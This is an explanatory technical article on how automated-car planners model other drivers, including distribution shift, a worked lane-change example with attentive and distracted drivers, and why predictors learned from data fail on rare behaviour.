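# Robustness of planners to unmodelled behaviour by other agents: attentive and distracted drivers

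## How a planner uses a model of other drivers

An automated car has software that steers, accelerates and brakes it in traffic. Most of the vehicles around it have human drivers, and the car has to commit to a movement before anyone can know what those drivers will do. The planner is the part of the software that picks the movement, by comparing the expected outcomes of several candidates and taking the best. These outcomes depend on other road users, so the planner needs an agent model, which is whatever it uses to predict their behaviour. Every agent model covers a limited set of behaviours, called its modelled class. The behaviour of a driver who looks down at a phone for three seconds may fall outside this class, and a lane change that the planner rated as safe may then end in a collision. How much harm such a driver can cause depends first on how the planner uses its predictions.

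### The planning cycle

Suppose the car is in the middle lane of a motorway, closing on a slow truck, with another driver a little way back in the left lane. Several times a second, the planner receives the position, speed and heading of every nearby vehicle, and the agent model uses these to predict one or more paths for each vehicle over the next few seconds. The planner then scores its candidate plans, which here are to brake behind the truck, move left now, or move left after the other driver has passed. Each score combines the progress the car would make with penalties for harsh braking, straying from the lane and coming close to other cars. The car carries out only the first fraction of a second of the candidate with the best score. The planner then discards the rest and makes a new plan from fresh observations.

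Control engineers use the term model predictive control for planning with a model and replanning after each new observation. Replanning limits the effect of a poor prediction, because the planner can correct it at the next observation. But the correction comes too late if the car has already crossed the lane line in front of a driver who is not braking.

Safety can enter the score as one more penalty, or it can stand apart as a limit. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, took the second course for a small drone flying around a walking person: minimise the total cost of the path, subject to

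P(collision at any step up to the horizon) ≤ P_th

with the threshold P_th set at 1 percent. A threshold of zero would often leave the robot unable to move, since a cautious prediction gives some probability to almost every place the person could reach. The probability in this limit comes from the agent model, so the guarantee holds only as far as the model does.

Many planners predict what other drivers will do before evaluating their own candidate actions, an arrangement known as predict-then-plan. The other driver's predicted path is then the same whether the car brakes or cuts in. Other planners make a separate prediction for each candidate. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) sample possible responses to each candidate action and average the cost and collision risk over them. They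 report safer and more efficient driving than with predict-then-plan in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next. According to *INTERACT* (2026), most existing predictors still use only past movements and take no account of what the car intends to do.

### Three ways to treat another driver

The simplest agent model treats the other car as a moving obstacle. It predicts the car's path, often by assuming that the car will keep its present speed and direction, and the planner avoids that path. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, call the resulting behaviour physically safe but defensive and hard for others to read. A poster for *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* illustrates this defensiveness with a car that merges behind a human driver when it treats the driver as an obstacle,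 but merges ahead when its model includes the driver's braking.

A black-box predictor is an agent model, usually a neural network, that engineers fit directly to recorded movements without assuming what the driver wants. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) tested a small network that took in the recent history of both cars, their current states and the automated car's plan, and predicted the human driver's next several actions. Such a network can in principle learn any regularity in the recordings, but its structure doesn't encode even people's dislike of collisions, so it has to learn that from the data too.

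The reward-based model puts the assumption in from the start. It treats the other driver as someone who chooses actions that score well on a reward function, nearly always a weighted sum:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature of the situation, and each w is the weight the driver gives it. Swamy and colleagues used five features: closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, harsh acceleration or steering, and leaving the road. A driver who weights closeness to the other car heavily leaves room for it to merge, while one who weights progress heavily closes the gap. The model predicts the driver's actions by searching for the sequence with the highest total reward over the next few steps. Swamy and colleagues also give the modelled driver the automated car's future plan, which they concede is a very strong assumption, close to mind-reading. In *Planning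 for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built an early planner of this kind that could choose movements for their effect on the other driver, such as merging in front of someone to slow them down.

The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. It starts with a guess at the weights, works out which paths those weights favour, compares them with the paths people drove, and adjusts the weights until the recorded paths become as probable as possible. If drivers in the recordings keep their distance even when they could save time by driving closer, the weight on closeness rises.

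Engineers can learn one set of weights for all drivers or more than one. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) learned a distribution of rewards in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, objecting that most earlier methods assumed a single reward behind all the behaviour in a dataset. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that, on recorded highway driving, separate weights for each driver gave more accurate and robust models than one shared set. In either case, engineers choose the features by hand, and the method cannot discover that drivers care about something no feature expresses.

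Nobody drives exactly as a reward function dictates, so most of these models let the driver choose noisily:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here the value of an action is the total reward the driver can expect after taking it. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all available actions turns the results into probabilities. Suppose that braking to let the car in has value 3 and holding speed has value 2. With β = 0, the values have no effect and each action has probability one half. With β = 1, the driver brakes about 73 percent of the time, and with β = 5, more than 99 percent. As β grows without limit, the driver becomes a perfect optimiser. β usually represents how rational the person is, though Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how far to trust the model.

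### Chance and model error

Under the model, a driver with β = 1 holds speed about one time in four. If real drivers in that position do so at the same rate, one driver holding speed is no evidence against the model, and the planner has already accounted for this randomness in the score of every candidate. The model is wrong if half of real drivers hold speed, or if some do something to which it assigns zero probability. A single encounter is seldom enough to distinguish randomness from model error. That requires comparing predicted and observed frequencies over many similar encounters.

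When a planner's model of other drivers is correct, its designers can make it as safe as they want by lowering the collision threshold. If the model is wrong, the threshold is no longer a reliable measure of the actual risk, and a planner set to a 1 percent threshold may run a 10 percent risk of collision.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the reward-based driver model from one of the first planners of this type and tested it on recorded highway traffic. The model matched the human driver's manoeuvre, such as a lane change, in only 40 percent of predictions. Some of the misses may be due to chance, since the model returns one best action even where a person might reasonably have taken either of two, but chance is unlikely to explain a 60 percent miss rate. The model also carried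 out its manoeuvres differently from human drivers. They tested only one model on one kind of road, and did not measure how its errors would affect a planner.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Errors often appear when a model is used outside the conditions in which it worked. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or behaviour that engineers fitted a model to and those that occur in use. In models of other drivers, it takes four forms, which need different remedies.

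A known type of driver may become more common than the model assumes. Suppose a model has two types, relaxed drivers who close a gap 2 percent of the time and hurried drivers who close it half the time, and was fitted on roads where one driver in ten is hurried. It gives an unfamiliar driver about a 7 percent chance of closing the gap. On a commuter route where four in ten drivers are hurried, the actual chance is about 21 percent. The model still describes each type correctly but has the wrong proportions, so re-estimating the proportions corrects the error, as does watching a driver for a few seconds before moving.

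Sometimes the model has a parameter for the relevant quantity, but its current value lies outside the range in the recordings used to fit the model. For example, a heavily loaded van might brake and accelerate only half as hard as the cars in the data. Swamy and colleagues simulated something close to this by halving the limits on the human driver's acceleration and steering. The change happened to help in their merging task because the slower driver left the gap open, but it would have hurt performance if the automated car had needed the other driver to brake hard.

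Behaviour can also lie outside the modelled class, so that no setting of the parameters reproduces it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who pays no attention to ice. In its simplified road world, a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4, and a driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice drives straight over two patches next to parked cars. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver knows about the ice, so it would have to explain the route by indifference to hitting parked cars or by a liking for ice. It would then mispredict the same driver on a dry road, where he steers round parked cars. A model that assumes attention has the same problem with a distracted driver. Whether a behaviour is inside the class also depends on the model. The planner in Sadigh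 and colleagues (2018) includes attention level among the things it estimates, so it can represent inattention as another value of a parameter.

The remaining form arises when the automated car's own new policy changes how others respond. Swamy and colleagues collected data in which their car drove at constant speed near a simulated human driver, then gave the planner the task of getting past two trucks by merging left, ideally in front of that driver. The recordings showed people responding mildly to a car that kept its lane, but included no responses to a car cutting in. Planning with the network took the car into situations missing from its training data, where prediction errors can compound. A predictor with error rate ε may accumulate errors of order εT² over T steps, so predicting twice as far ahead can quadruple the accumulated error. More driving with the same planner did not fix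 this, because the car had learned to wait behind and so never gathered data on the merge.

### Why average prediction error does not measure planning risk

Developers usually grade predictors by average displacement error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the time steps of a recording. Final displacement error is the same distance at the last step. Both are easy to compute, but neither accounts for how the planner will use the prediction.

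Over a hundred merges, one predictor might be wrong by half a metre in 99 of them and by ten metres in the last, where the driver did not brake, giving an average error of about 0.6 metres. Another might be wrong by 0.8 metres every time. The first has the lower average error but makes the only dangerous one. The direction of an error also matters. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a predicted path may run only slightly to one side of the true one and yet pass through a car in the next lane, so a small error can mean that the model has predicted a crash.

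Another defect of recordings is that the other drivers in them respond to what the recorded car did, whereas on the road they respond to the automated car, whose movements depend on its predictor. Tran, Wu and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) by running eight predictors with two planners in a traffic simulator and scoring the driving for safety, efficiency and comfort. Prediction error on fixed recordings had no reliable relation to the driving score, but error measured while the car drove had a strong one. The difference between the two ways of measuring error accounted for 77 percent of the mismatch between error on recordings and driving score with the simpler planner, and 70 percent with the more elaborate one. Computation speed also mattered. When the elaborate planner had to work in real time, the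 assumption that everyone keeps a constant velocity scored 0.753, while LaneGCN, a neural network that uses the road map, scored 0.637. LaneGCN took 24 milliseconds per prediction and the constant-velocity rule took one. Eight predictors are a small sample for a correlation, but later work with current methods has not re-established error on fixed recordings as a reliable measure of driving performance.

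In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested three learned predictors with one planner in 9,059 scenes from real traffic. Lower displacement error went with somewhat worse overall driving (correlations of −0.34 to −0.40 between accuracy and the driving score) and had almost no relation to collisions. The correlation is probably negative partly because of the scenes, since cars in a slow queue move too little for predictions to miss by much, but they also make little progress. Their replacement metric, which gives predictors a higher score for covering several possible manoeuvres in critical scenes, reached correlations of only 0.18 to 0.27.

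Measures based on consequences do better, at least for grading whole planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) multiplied three scores from fixed recordings, for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and making progress. The product ranked eight published systems in nearly the same order as a closed-loop test (rank correlation 0.90), though eight is again a small number. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that some rankings still reverse between the two kinds of test, and treats scores from recordings as a proxy that cannot replace a test in which other vehicles react.

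A prediction error affects the planner when it changes which candidate plan is chosen, and the change can even be for the better. Swamy and colleagues simulated an aggressive driver who tries to stay ahead of the automated car. Their reward-based model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, so the car merged in front of him, and over the whole run it collected more reward than a car planning with the neural network. The planner looked only a short way ahead, and the false prediction happened to compensate for this. They warn that the same combination could do particularly badly in other traffic.

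## One lane change, an attentive driver and a distracted driver

Suppose the automated car on the motorway moves left ahead of the other driver instead of waiting behind the truck. It enters the left lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with the other driver 15 m behind at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The gap shrinks by 5 m every second until the driver brakes. If the car holds its speed and the driver always brakes at 3 m/s², the result depends only on the driver's response time.

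### The merge in numbers

The driver closes 5 m for each second of response time, and then some more while braking removes the 5 m/s difference in speed. With response time t in seconds, the total in metres is:

distance closed = 5t + 5²/(2 × 3) ≈ 5t + 4.2

An attentive driver who responds in 1.0 s closes 9.2 m of the gap, leaving 5.8 m. A distracted driver who takes 2.5 s would need 16.7 m and has only 15 m. This driver starts to brake with 2.5 m left, which cuts the speed difference from 5 m/s to √(5² − 2 × 3 × 2.5), or about 3.2 m/s (roughly 11 km/h), by the time they hit the back of the car. The longest response time that avoids contact is about 2.2 s.

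Now suppose that 5 percent of drivers are distracted. The mean response time is 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 1.075 s, and a planner that puts this mean into the formula predicts that the driver closes 9.5 m, which looks safe. Averaging the two distances instead also gives 9.5 m. But a crash depends on whether the distance an individual driver closes exceeds a threshold. No driver in this population responds in 1.075 s, and the 5 percent who take 2.5 s crash.

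The planner has to work out the result for each kind of driver and only then take the average. Give a completed merge a value of 1, a crash a value of −1,000 and staying in lane a value of zero. With 5 percent distracted drivers, merging is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49. If the distracted share is p, merging pays only when

(1 − p) − 1,000p > 0, that is, when p < 1/1,001

The 5 percent share is about fifty times too high for merging to be worthwhile. The loss of 1,000 is arbitrary, but at 5 percent any loss more than 19 times the gain from merging leads to the same decision. A planner whose agent model contains only attentive drivers sets p to zero and merges every time. Recordings can't easily justify that zero, because engineers would need about 3,000 comparable merges without one late response to show with 95 percent confidence even that p is below 1 in 1,001.

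### What distraction does to glances, response time and braking

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts drivers as distracted when they turn their attention from driving to another activity. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) lists eating, talking to passengers, adjusting the radio and using a phone as examples of distraction. Researchers usually separate visual, manual and cognitive distraction, according to whether the activity takes the driver's eyes, hands or thoughts off driving, and texting does all three.

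Visual distraction is the easiest kind of distraction to connect to the merge. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) surveys more than 175 behavioural studies. Experienced drivers can keep their lane using only peripheral vision, but drivers forced to rely on it respond slowly when the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. Someone reading a phone may therefore keep their lane and look no different from an attentive driver until the merging car moves over.

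A distracted driver's delay in responding depends on how much of the glance away from the road remains when the car enters the lane. NHTSA's safety campaign gives a round figure of 5 seconds for the time a driver's eyes are off the road to read or send a text. If the driver brakes 1.0 s after looking up, the merge ends in a crash when more than about 1.2 s of the glance remain as the car enters the lane. If the car enters at a random point in a 5-second glance, a crash happens 77 percent of the time. The figure is 42 percent for a 2-second glance and zero for a 1-second glance. If more than 2 seconds remain, the driver hits the car at the full 5 m/s without having braked. No fixed delay, including the 2.5 s in the example, describes all distracted drivers.

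A manual task such as eating leaves the driver's eyes free, and probably matters most when the driver has to swerve. Cognitive distraction is harder to detect from outside the car, because the driver may be looking straight at the hazard. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe "looked but failed to see" errors, in which drivers at T-junctions pull out in front of a motorcycle or car that was in plain view.

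In *CoCAtt* (Wijayaratne, Shen and colleagues, 2021), 11 people drove in a simulator while answering spoken questions about the angle between the hands of an imagined clock. Their gaze concentrated on the centre of the scene, and they checked the rear mirror less than when they had no questions. The questions affected their gaze less than the direction they meant to turn did, and all the participants were between 19 and 28. Researchers disagree about what such narrowing means. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, more recent work suggests that mental load reduces sensitivity across the whole visual field, not just at its edges.

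The example has both drivers brake at 3 m/s², which probably understates how hard the distracted driver would brake. People brake harder when the situation is more urgent, as it is for a driver who looks up late. Braking at 5 m/s² would narrowly avoid the crash even if it began after 2.5 s. A planner could not count on that, because the driver may still be looking down.

### How common distraction is and how far it raises crash risk

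NHTSA attributes 3,208 deaths and more than 315,000 injuries in 2024 to crashes involving distracted drivers, and reports that 8 percent of fatal crashes involved such drivers. Deaths fell 2.3 percent from the year before, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*. NHTSA counts 404 fatal crashes with reported phone use, 14 percent of the fatal crashes that involved distraction. These figures are probably too low because there is no standard method for reporting distraction after a crash, as AutoConnectedCar's *Three Thousand Distraction-Affected Crashes in 2024 Show Lead to Road to Zero* (2026) notes.

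Crash counts don't measure how likely it is that the driver behind is distracted now. NHTSA's roadside survey comes closer, with observers seeing 4.5 percent of drivers handling a hand-held device in 2024, up from 2.2 percent in 2015, according to the National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving*. NHTSA interprets such percentages as the share of drivers at an average moment in daylight. The 5 percent in the example is therefore close to the observed rate for devices alone, and observers cannot detect drivers who are lost in thought.

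Most of those drivers will still respond in time, since they look up often and may put the phone aside in dense traffic. But the break-even share is so low that merging may still not be worthwhile. If 4.5 percent of drivers are handling a device, one in 45 of them responding too late is enough to reach that share.

The best evidence on crash risk comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), a US study that used cameras and sensors in vehicles to record the everyday driving of more than 3,000 people for up to a year each. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) analysed 905 crashes from the study that caused injury or property damage. Nearly 90 percent of them involved driver error, impairment or distraction, according to TheScienceBreaker's summary, *Distractions and emotions key factors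 in vehicle collisions*. According to the same summary, distracted drivers had double the crash risk, and drivers were distracted more than half the time.

NHTSA lists odds ratios from SHRP2 for separate activities. An odds ratio compares the odds of a crash during an activity with the odds in a reference condition, and because crashes are rare, it is close to a ratio of risks. Hand-held phone use as a whole has a ratio of 3.6 and took up 6.4 percent of driving time. Texting has a ratio of 6.1 and took up 1.9 percent. Dialling has the highest of these ratios, 12.2, though its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.6 to 26.4. It took up only 0.1 percent of driving time, which is still about the break-even share for the merge.

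Other analyses of recorded everyday driving give lower figures. The AAA Foundation's *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* reports ratios of 1.83 for phone tasks that need the eyes and hands, and 2.22 for texting. It used a case-crossover design, which compares a driver's behaviour just before a crash with the same driver's behaviour at other times, so that people who text a lot and also drive badly don't inflate the result. It compared phone use with driving without any visible secondary task, which can include tired drivers, while Dingus and colleagues compared it with alert, attentive and sober driving. The true effect of texting is uncertain by a factor of two or three, although both analyses show that it raises the risk.

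The planner cannot use these ratios directly in its sum, because they cover every kind of crash, including those in which a distracted driver drifts out of lane. The sum requires the chance of a late response to this merge.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

The attentive driver's 1.0 s in the example is also a simplification. Average response times to a braking car ahead have ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 s across published experiments, and differences in the time gap between the two vehicles when braking began accounted for 88 percent of that variation. Drivers respond sooner when a conflict develops quickly. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) likewise objects to general reaction times that ignore the type of conflict. In a head-on conflict, drivers often see the other vehicle and then wait, because it may still return to its lane.

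Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, built a reference model that takes this into account. The name NIEON stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In the model, the driver starts with an expectation, such as that the vehicle ahead will keep going, and responds once enough surprising evidence has accumulated against it. To fit the rear-end version, Waymo's researchers marked two moments in recordings of real conflicts. The first is when surprising evidence appears, for instance brake lights on a clear road. The second is when the evidence has become conclusive, which they took to be when the image of the vehicle ahead widens at 0.05 radians per second. The interval between them is the ramp-up time, and the fitted relation, in seconds, is:

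response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A car 1.8 m wide, 15 m ahead and closing at 5 m/s, widens in the driver's view at 0.04 radians per second, and this rate reaches 0.05 about 0.3 s later. The formula then gives a response time of 0.8 s. Waymo uses separate fits for other kinds of conflict, so this is only a rough guide to a merge, but it supports 1.0 s as a reasonable value for the example.

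The fit uses 36 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, which remained after the researchers removed 14 conflicts in which the driver looked away from the road and one in which the driver was drowsy. Even among these attentive drivers, ramp-up time explains only about 30 percent of the variation in response time (a correlation of 0.55). NIEON uses a single predicted value for each situation, so it also leaves out the slower attentive drivers.

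The NIEON model then takes evasive action. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, which Waymo released in 2022 and the engineering society SAE published in 2026, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues let the model brake at up to 8.3 m/s², reached in under 0.3 s, or swerve while braking. They compared it with Waymo's system in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which the simulated car was always responding to someone else's surprising action. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84 percent. The set is small, and Waymo was testing its own product.

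NIEON copies the automated car's driving until the conflict starts, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. Scanlon and colleagues also state that no real driver is as consistently attentive as the model, which makes it a demanding standard for the automated car's own responses. It would be a poor model of the driver behind the merging car, because its designers deliberately left out distracted drivers. With a 0.8 s response and NIEON's hard braking, the driver in the example closes the gap by only about 6 m, and the merge looks even safer than before.

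In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with TU Delft. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would respond, while ReD also simulates how the driver revises beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. ReD can slow down before a conflict begins, and it doesn't require hand-labelled recordings. But like NIEON, it represents a careful and competent driver.

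### Two ways to represent distraction

Designers have modelled distracted drivers by delaying what the driver perceives, or by making the driver care less about collisions.

*HMIway-env*, a driving simulator by Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, models distraction as delay. At each time step, an attentive driver chooses a new action, while a distracted one repeats its last action until attention returns. Apart from the effect of any alert the driver accepts, the driver switches between the two states with fixed probabilities. In one setting, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability 0.2 per step and a distracted one recovers with probability 0.8. Distractions then last 1.25 steps on average, and only 4 percent last more than two. Engineers would have to choose these probabilities carefully, because long distractions are what cause crashes.

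Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, used a reward-based model instead. They learned a driver's weights from demonstrations in a simulator, then lowered the weights on collision avoidance by hand to produce a distracted driver. The paper describes this driver as someone who may not notice the automated car's movement, but in its equations both attentive and distracted drivers know the car's plan in advance, as in the work of Swamy and colleagues. The modelled distracted driver therefore expects the merge but gives little weight to avoiding a collision.

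The difference matters even when both versions predict the same crash. Suppose that the driver with the lower weight begins to brake at once, but only at 0.5 m/s². This constant rate is a simplification, since a full reward-based model would adjust the braking as the gap closed. At 15 m the driver hits the car at 3.2 m/s, exactly as the delayed driver does. With a gap of 20 m, the predictions separate:

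| Modelled driver | Starts braking | Braking rate | Gap of 15 m | Gap of 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | after 1.0 s | 3 m/s² | clears by 5.8 m | clears by 10.8 m |
| Distracted, as delayed perception | after 2.5 s | 3 m/s² | hits at 3.2 m/s | clears by 3.3 m |
| Distracted, as lower weight on collisions | at once | 0.5 m/s² | hits at 3.2 m/s | hits at 2.2 m/s |

Five more metres are enough for the delayed driver but not for the indifferent one. One second into the merge, the indifferent driver has slowed by 0.5 m/s, while the attentive and delayed drivers have not slowed. A planner that treats early braking as a sign of attention would therefore rate the indifferent driver as the most attentive of the three.

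Changing the reward weights to penalise closeness only at very short range could produce late, hard braking. The modelled driver would then brake at a particular distance from the car, however long the approach had taken, whereas a driver reading a phone brakes after looking up, whatever the distance.

Neither representation has been strongly validated. Gopinath and colleagues showed people clips from their simulator and asked how distracted and how risky the driving looked, which tests whether the driving is plausible to viewers. Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner on people using phones, but they adjusted the weights in their model of a distracted driver by hand. The evidence on glances favours representing visual distraction as a delay. A lower weight suits an aggressive driver who sees the car and will not make room. Cognitive distraction may need something between these two representations,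 such as a driver who accumulates evidence more slowly than NIEON does.

The choice also affects what the planner can infer from watching a driver. Suppose the driver behind has kept a generous distance for the past minute and then picks up a phone. In a model based on weights, that minute is evidence that the driver cares about avoiding collisions, so the merge looks safe. If the model is based on delay instead, the minute shows only that the driver was attentive then, and the driver may already be looking down.

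## Why predictors learned from data fail on unfamiliar drivers

In practice, black-box predictors predict common behaviour well and rare behaviour badly, and more data removes only some of the reasons. They seem to avoid having to choose whether delayed perception or a low weight on collisions explains a driver's behaviour. If the recordings contain drivers who look up late and then brake hard, the network can reproduce the pattern without anyone deciding what causes it.

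### Scarce examples and an averaged loss

Suppose the driver behind responds too late in 2 of every 1,000 merges, about twice the break-even share in the earlier example. A set of 100,000 recorded merges would include about 200 late responses, spread over many speeds, gaps and road layouts. Real recordings probably contain fewer useful examples, because people tend to merge into gaps so large that a late response has little visible effect.

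Very large datasets have the same imbalance. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained networks on 447,000 hours of Waymo's driving and report that less interesting behaviour, such as driving straight, still dominates the data. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases*, similarly note that recordings seldom show collision avoidance.

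Even finding the rare cases is difficult. Researchers often search for recordings that a predictor gets badly wrong, but *AMD* (2025) argues that this can select different cases for different predictors. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) compared three networks and found that about a third of the hardest 10 percent of cases for each network were not among the hardest for either of the other two. Some large errors therefore depend on the particular network, not only on how rare the case is.

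Training adds to the problem because it adjusts the network to lower its average loss over all examples. Baniodeh and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. Suppose a network puts the chance of a late response at 2 in 10,000 when the true rate is 2 in 1,000. Correcting this lowers the average loss by about 0.003 per merge. Learning to predict which of two equally likely lanes a driver will take, with 60 percent accuracy, lowers it by 0.020, about seven times as much. For planning, however, correcting the late-response estimate matters more. With the earlier values for a merge and a crash, merging is worth about −1.0 at the true rate but +0.8 at the network's estimate.

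A network that predicts a single path and minimises squared error does even worse. Its best prediction is the average path, and with 2 late drivers in 1,000, the average distance closed is only 1.5 cm more than the attentive driver's. *SAIL* (2026) shows a similar bias towards common behaviour in recorded traffic. In its example scenes of hard braking, the comparison predictor overshot the point where the vehicle stopped, as if the driver were braking in the usual, smooth way.

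The planner may also not receive the predictor's probabilities, even when they are correct. Baniodeh and colleagues sample 64 futures and condense them into 12 for scoring. An event with probability 0.002 would appear in a set of 64 samples only 12 percent of the time.

### What the inputs leave out

The networks in Baniodeh and colleagues receive each road user's size and five seconds of its positions, headings and speeds, but not where the driver is looking. A driver who reads a phone while staying in their lane leaves almost the same record as an attentive one, so even the best possible network would assign both the same average risk. More recordings would make that average more precise but would not help the network distinguish the two drivers.

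Baniodeh and colleagues found that their loss appeared to be approaching a floor as they added computation. They suspect that the limited inputs, the size of the dataset and the overlap between training examples contribute to this floor.

Some designers try to infer attention from motion. Arbabi and colleagues predict the acceleration of a driver on a main road, with another car about to join from a ramp, as

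acceleration = w₁ × (response to the car ahead) + w₂ × (response to the merging car)

and let a network re-estimate the two attention weights at every step. The weights always add up to one, so a driver who is watching neither car lies outside the modelled class. In the simulator that supplied their data, a driver attends to the merging car if that car will reach the merge point sufficiently early. Attention in this sense is closer to willingness to yield than to the direction of the driver's eyes.

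A network can also rely on a cue that appears too late. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts braking only once the brake lights are on, because that shortcut is easier to learn than the reasons people brake. Such a network would score well on most recordings, but a planner deciding whether to merge needs the prediction before the other driver acts.

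### Extrapolation without warning

A neural network returns a path for any input, even one unlike everything in its training data. Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting a neural network and a reward-based model to the same recorded traffic, then changing the test conditions. They trained the models on one exit of a roundabout and tested them on all exits, tested them on different maps, or added noise to the observed positions. The table gives average displacement error in metres.

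| Change at test time | Neural network, familiar data | Neural network, changed data | Reward-based model, familiar data | Reward-based model, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New roundabout exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Noisy positions | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

The network predicted better than the reward-based model in familiar conditions and much worse outside them. At the new exits, some of its predicted paths turned sharply towards the exit it had seen in training, or passed through obstacles. Five networks with different random starting weights often made the same wrong prediction, so their agreement was not a reliable sign of safety. The reward-based model's performance changed little because its features keep the predicted car on the road and away from other vehicles, but it also followed the given route when the map annotation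 was wrong.

These changes affected roads and sensor readings but not how people drove. The network was basic even for 2021, and the roundabout experiment had only 1,948 training examples. The results are good evidence that a network's error on familiar data is a poor guide to its error elsewhere, but they don't show how large the error would be for a driver who reacts late.

### How errors grow

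Many predictors work step by step, using each predicted position as input for the next. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at a step that starts from a familiar state, and let T be the number of steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of wrong steps would be εT. But one mistake can put the predicted car somewhere no recorded car has been, and every later step may then be wrong too. Adding up the steps that each mistake could spoil gives

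εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows in proportion to εT². This is the O(εT²) bound that Swamy and colleagues cite, where the O means that constant factors are left out. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, or five seconds at ten steps per second, εT is 0.5 and εT² is 25. The exact sum is about 13, so a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time on familiar states could get a quarter of the five seconds wrong.

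The bound describes a worst case in which the predictor never recovers. Arbabi and colleagues try to avoid this by running the predictor forward on its own outputs during training, so that it learns from the states its mistakes lead to. Baniodeh and colleagues restrict each movement to a fixed set of small displacements, and suspect that this coarseness stops tiny errors from building up.

The planner makes the shift larger by searching for unusual actions. Arbabi and colleagues point out that a planner exploring different options is likely to query its model about states absent from the recordings. It then picks the option with the best predicted result, which favours options whose results the model overestimates. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about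 1.5 too high on average. Errors are usually larger for unfamiliar manoeuvres, so this selection tends to push the car towards them.

An overly pessimistic prediction can last indefinitely. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that a merge will go badly, the car never tries it and never records the other driver's response, which would correct the prediction.

### The merge that two black-box predictors never learned

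Swamy and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019, in their simulated merge past two trucks. The trucks block the middle and right lanes of a three-lane road, and the automated car starts in the middle lane. The simulated human driver starts behind it, in the middle or left lane, and slows to make room if the car merges in front. That driver plans five steps ahead, using the same features and planning method that the reward-based model assumes.

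Swamy and colleagues first fitted a neural network and a reward-based model to recordings of the human driving alone. The two models made nearly the same predictions, but those predictions changed differently with the autonomous car's plan. The network's training data had no examples of the driver reacting to another car, so it predicted almost the same path whatever the autonomous car did, and the planner waited and merged behind the driver. The reward-based model included a feature for closeness to other cars, which still had some weight after this training. It therefore predicted that the driver would slow for a car in the way, and the planner merged in front, even though the training data had no examples of that manoeuvre.

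The researchers then gave the network interaction data in three ways. The off-policy version used the constant-speed recordings. The network couldn't extrapolate from the mild reactions in them, though the reward-based model improved when trained on the same data. The on-policy version alternated between driving with the current network and refitting it to the results, a standard remedy for compounding error, but this only produced more recordings of waiting.

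The third version, with idealised exploration, added recordings of a car that planned with the true model of the human, which no developer has for real drivers. These recordings contained the missing merges, and the network improved, but it needed about ten times as much data as the reward-based model. The paper is not entirely consistent about this result. Its text reports that the network reached the reward-based model's performance, but a figure caption notes that the car still let the human pass first on average. A method that learned the car's actions directly, with no model of the human, used several orders of magnitude more data and did not match the reward-based model.

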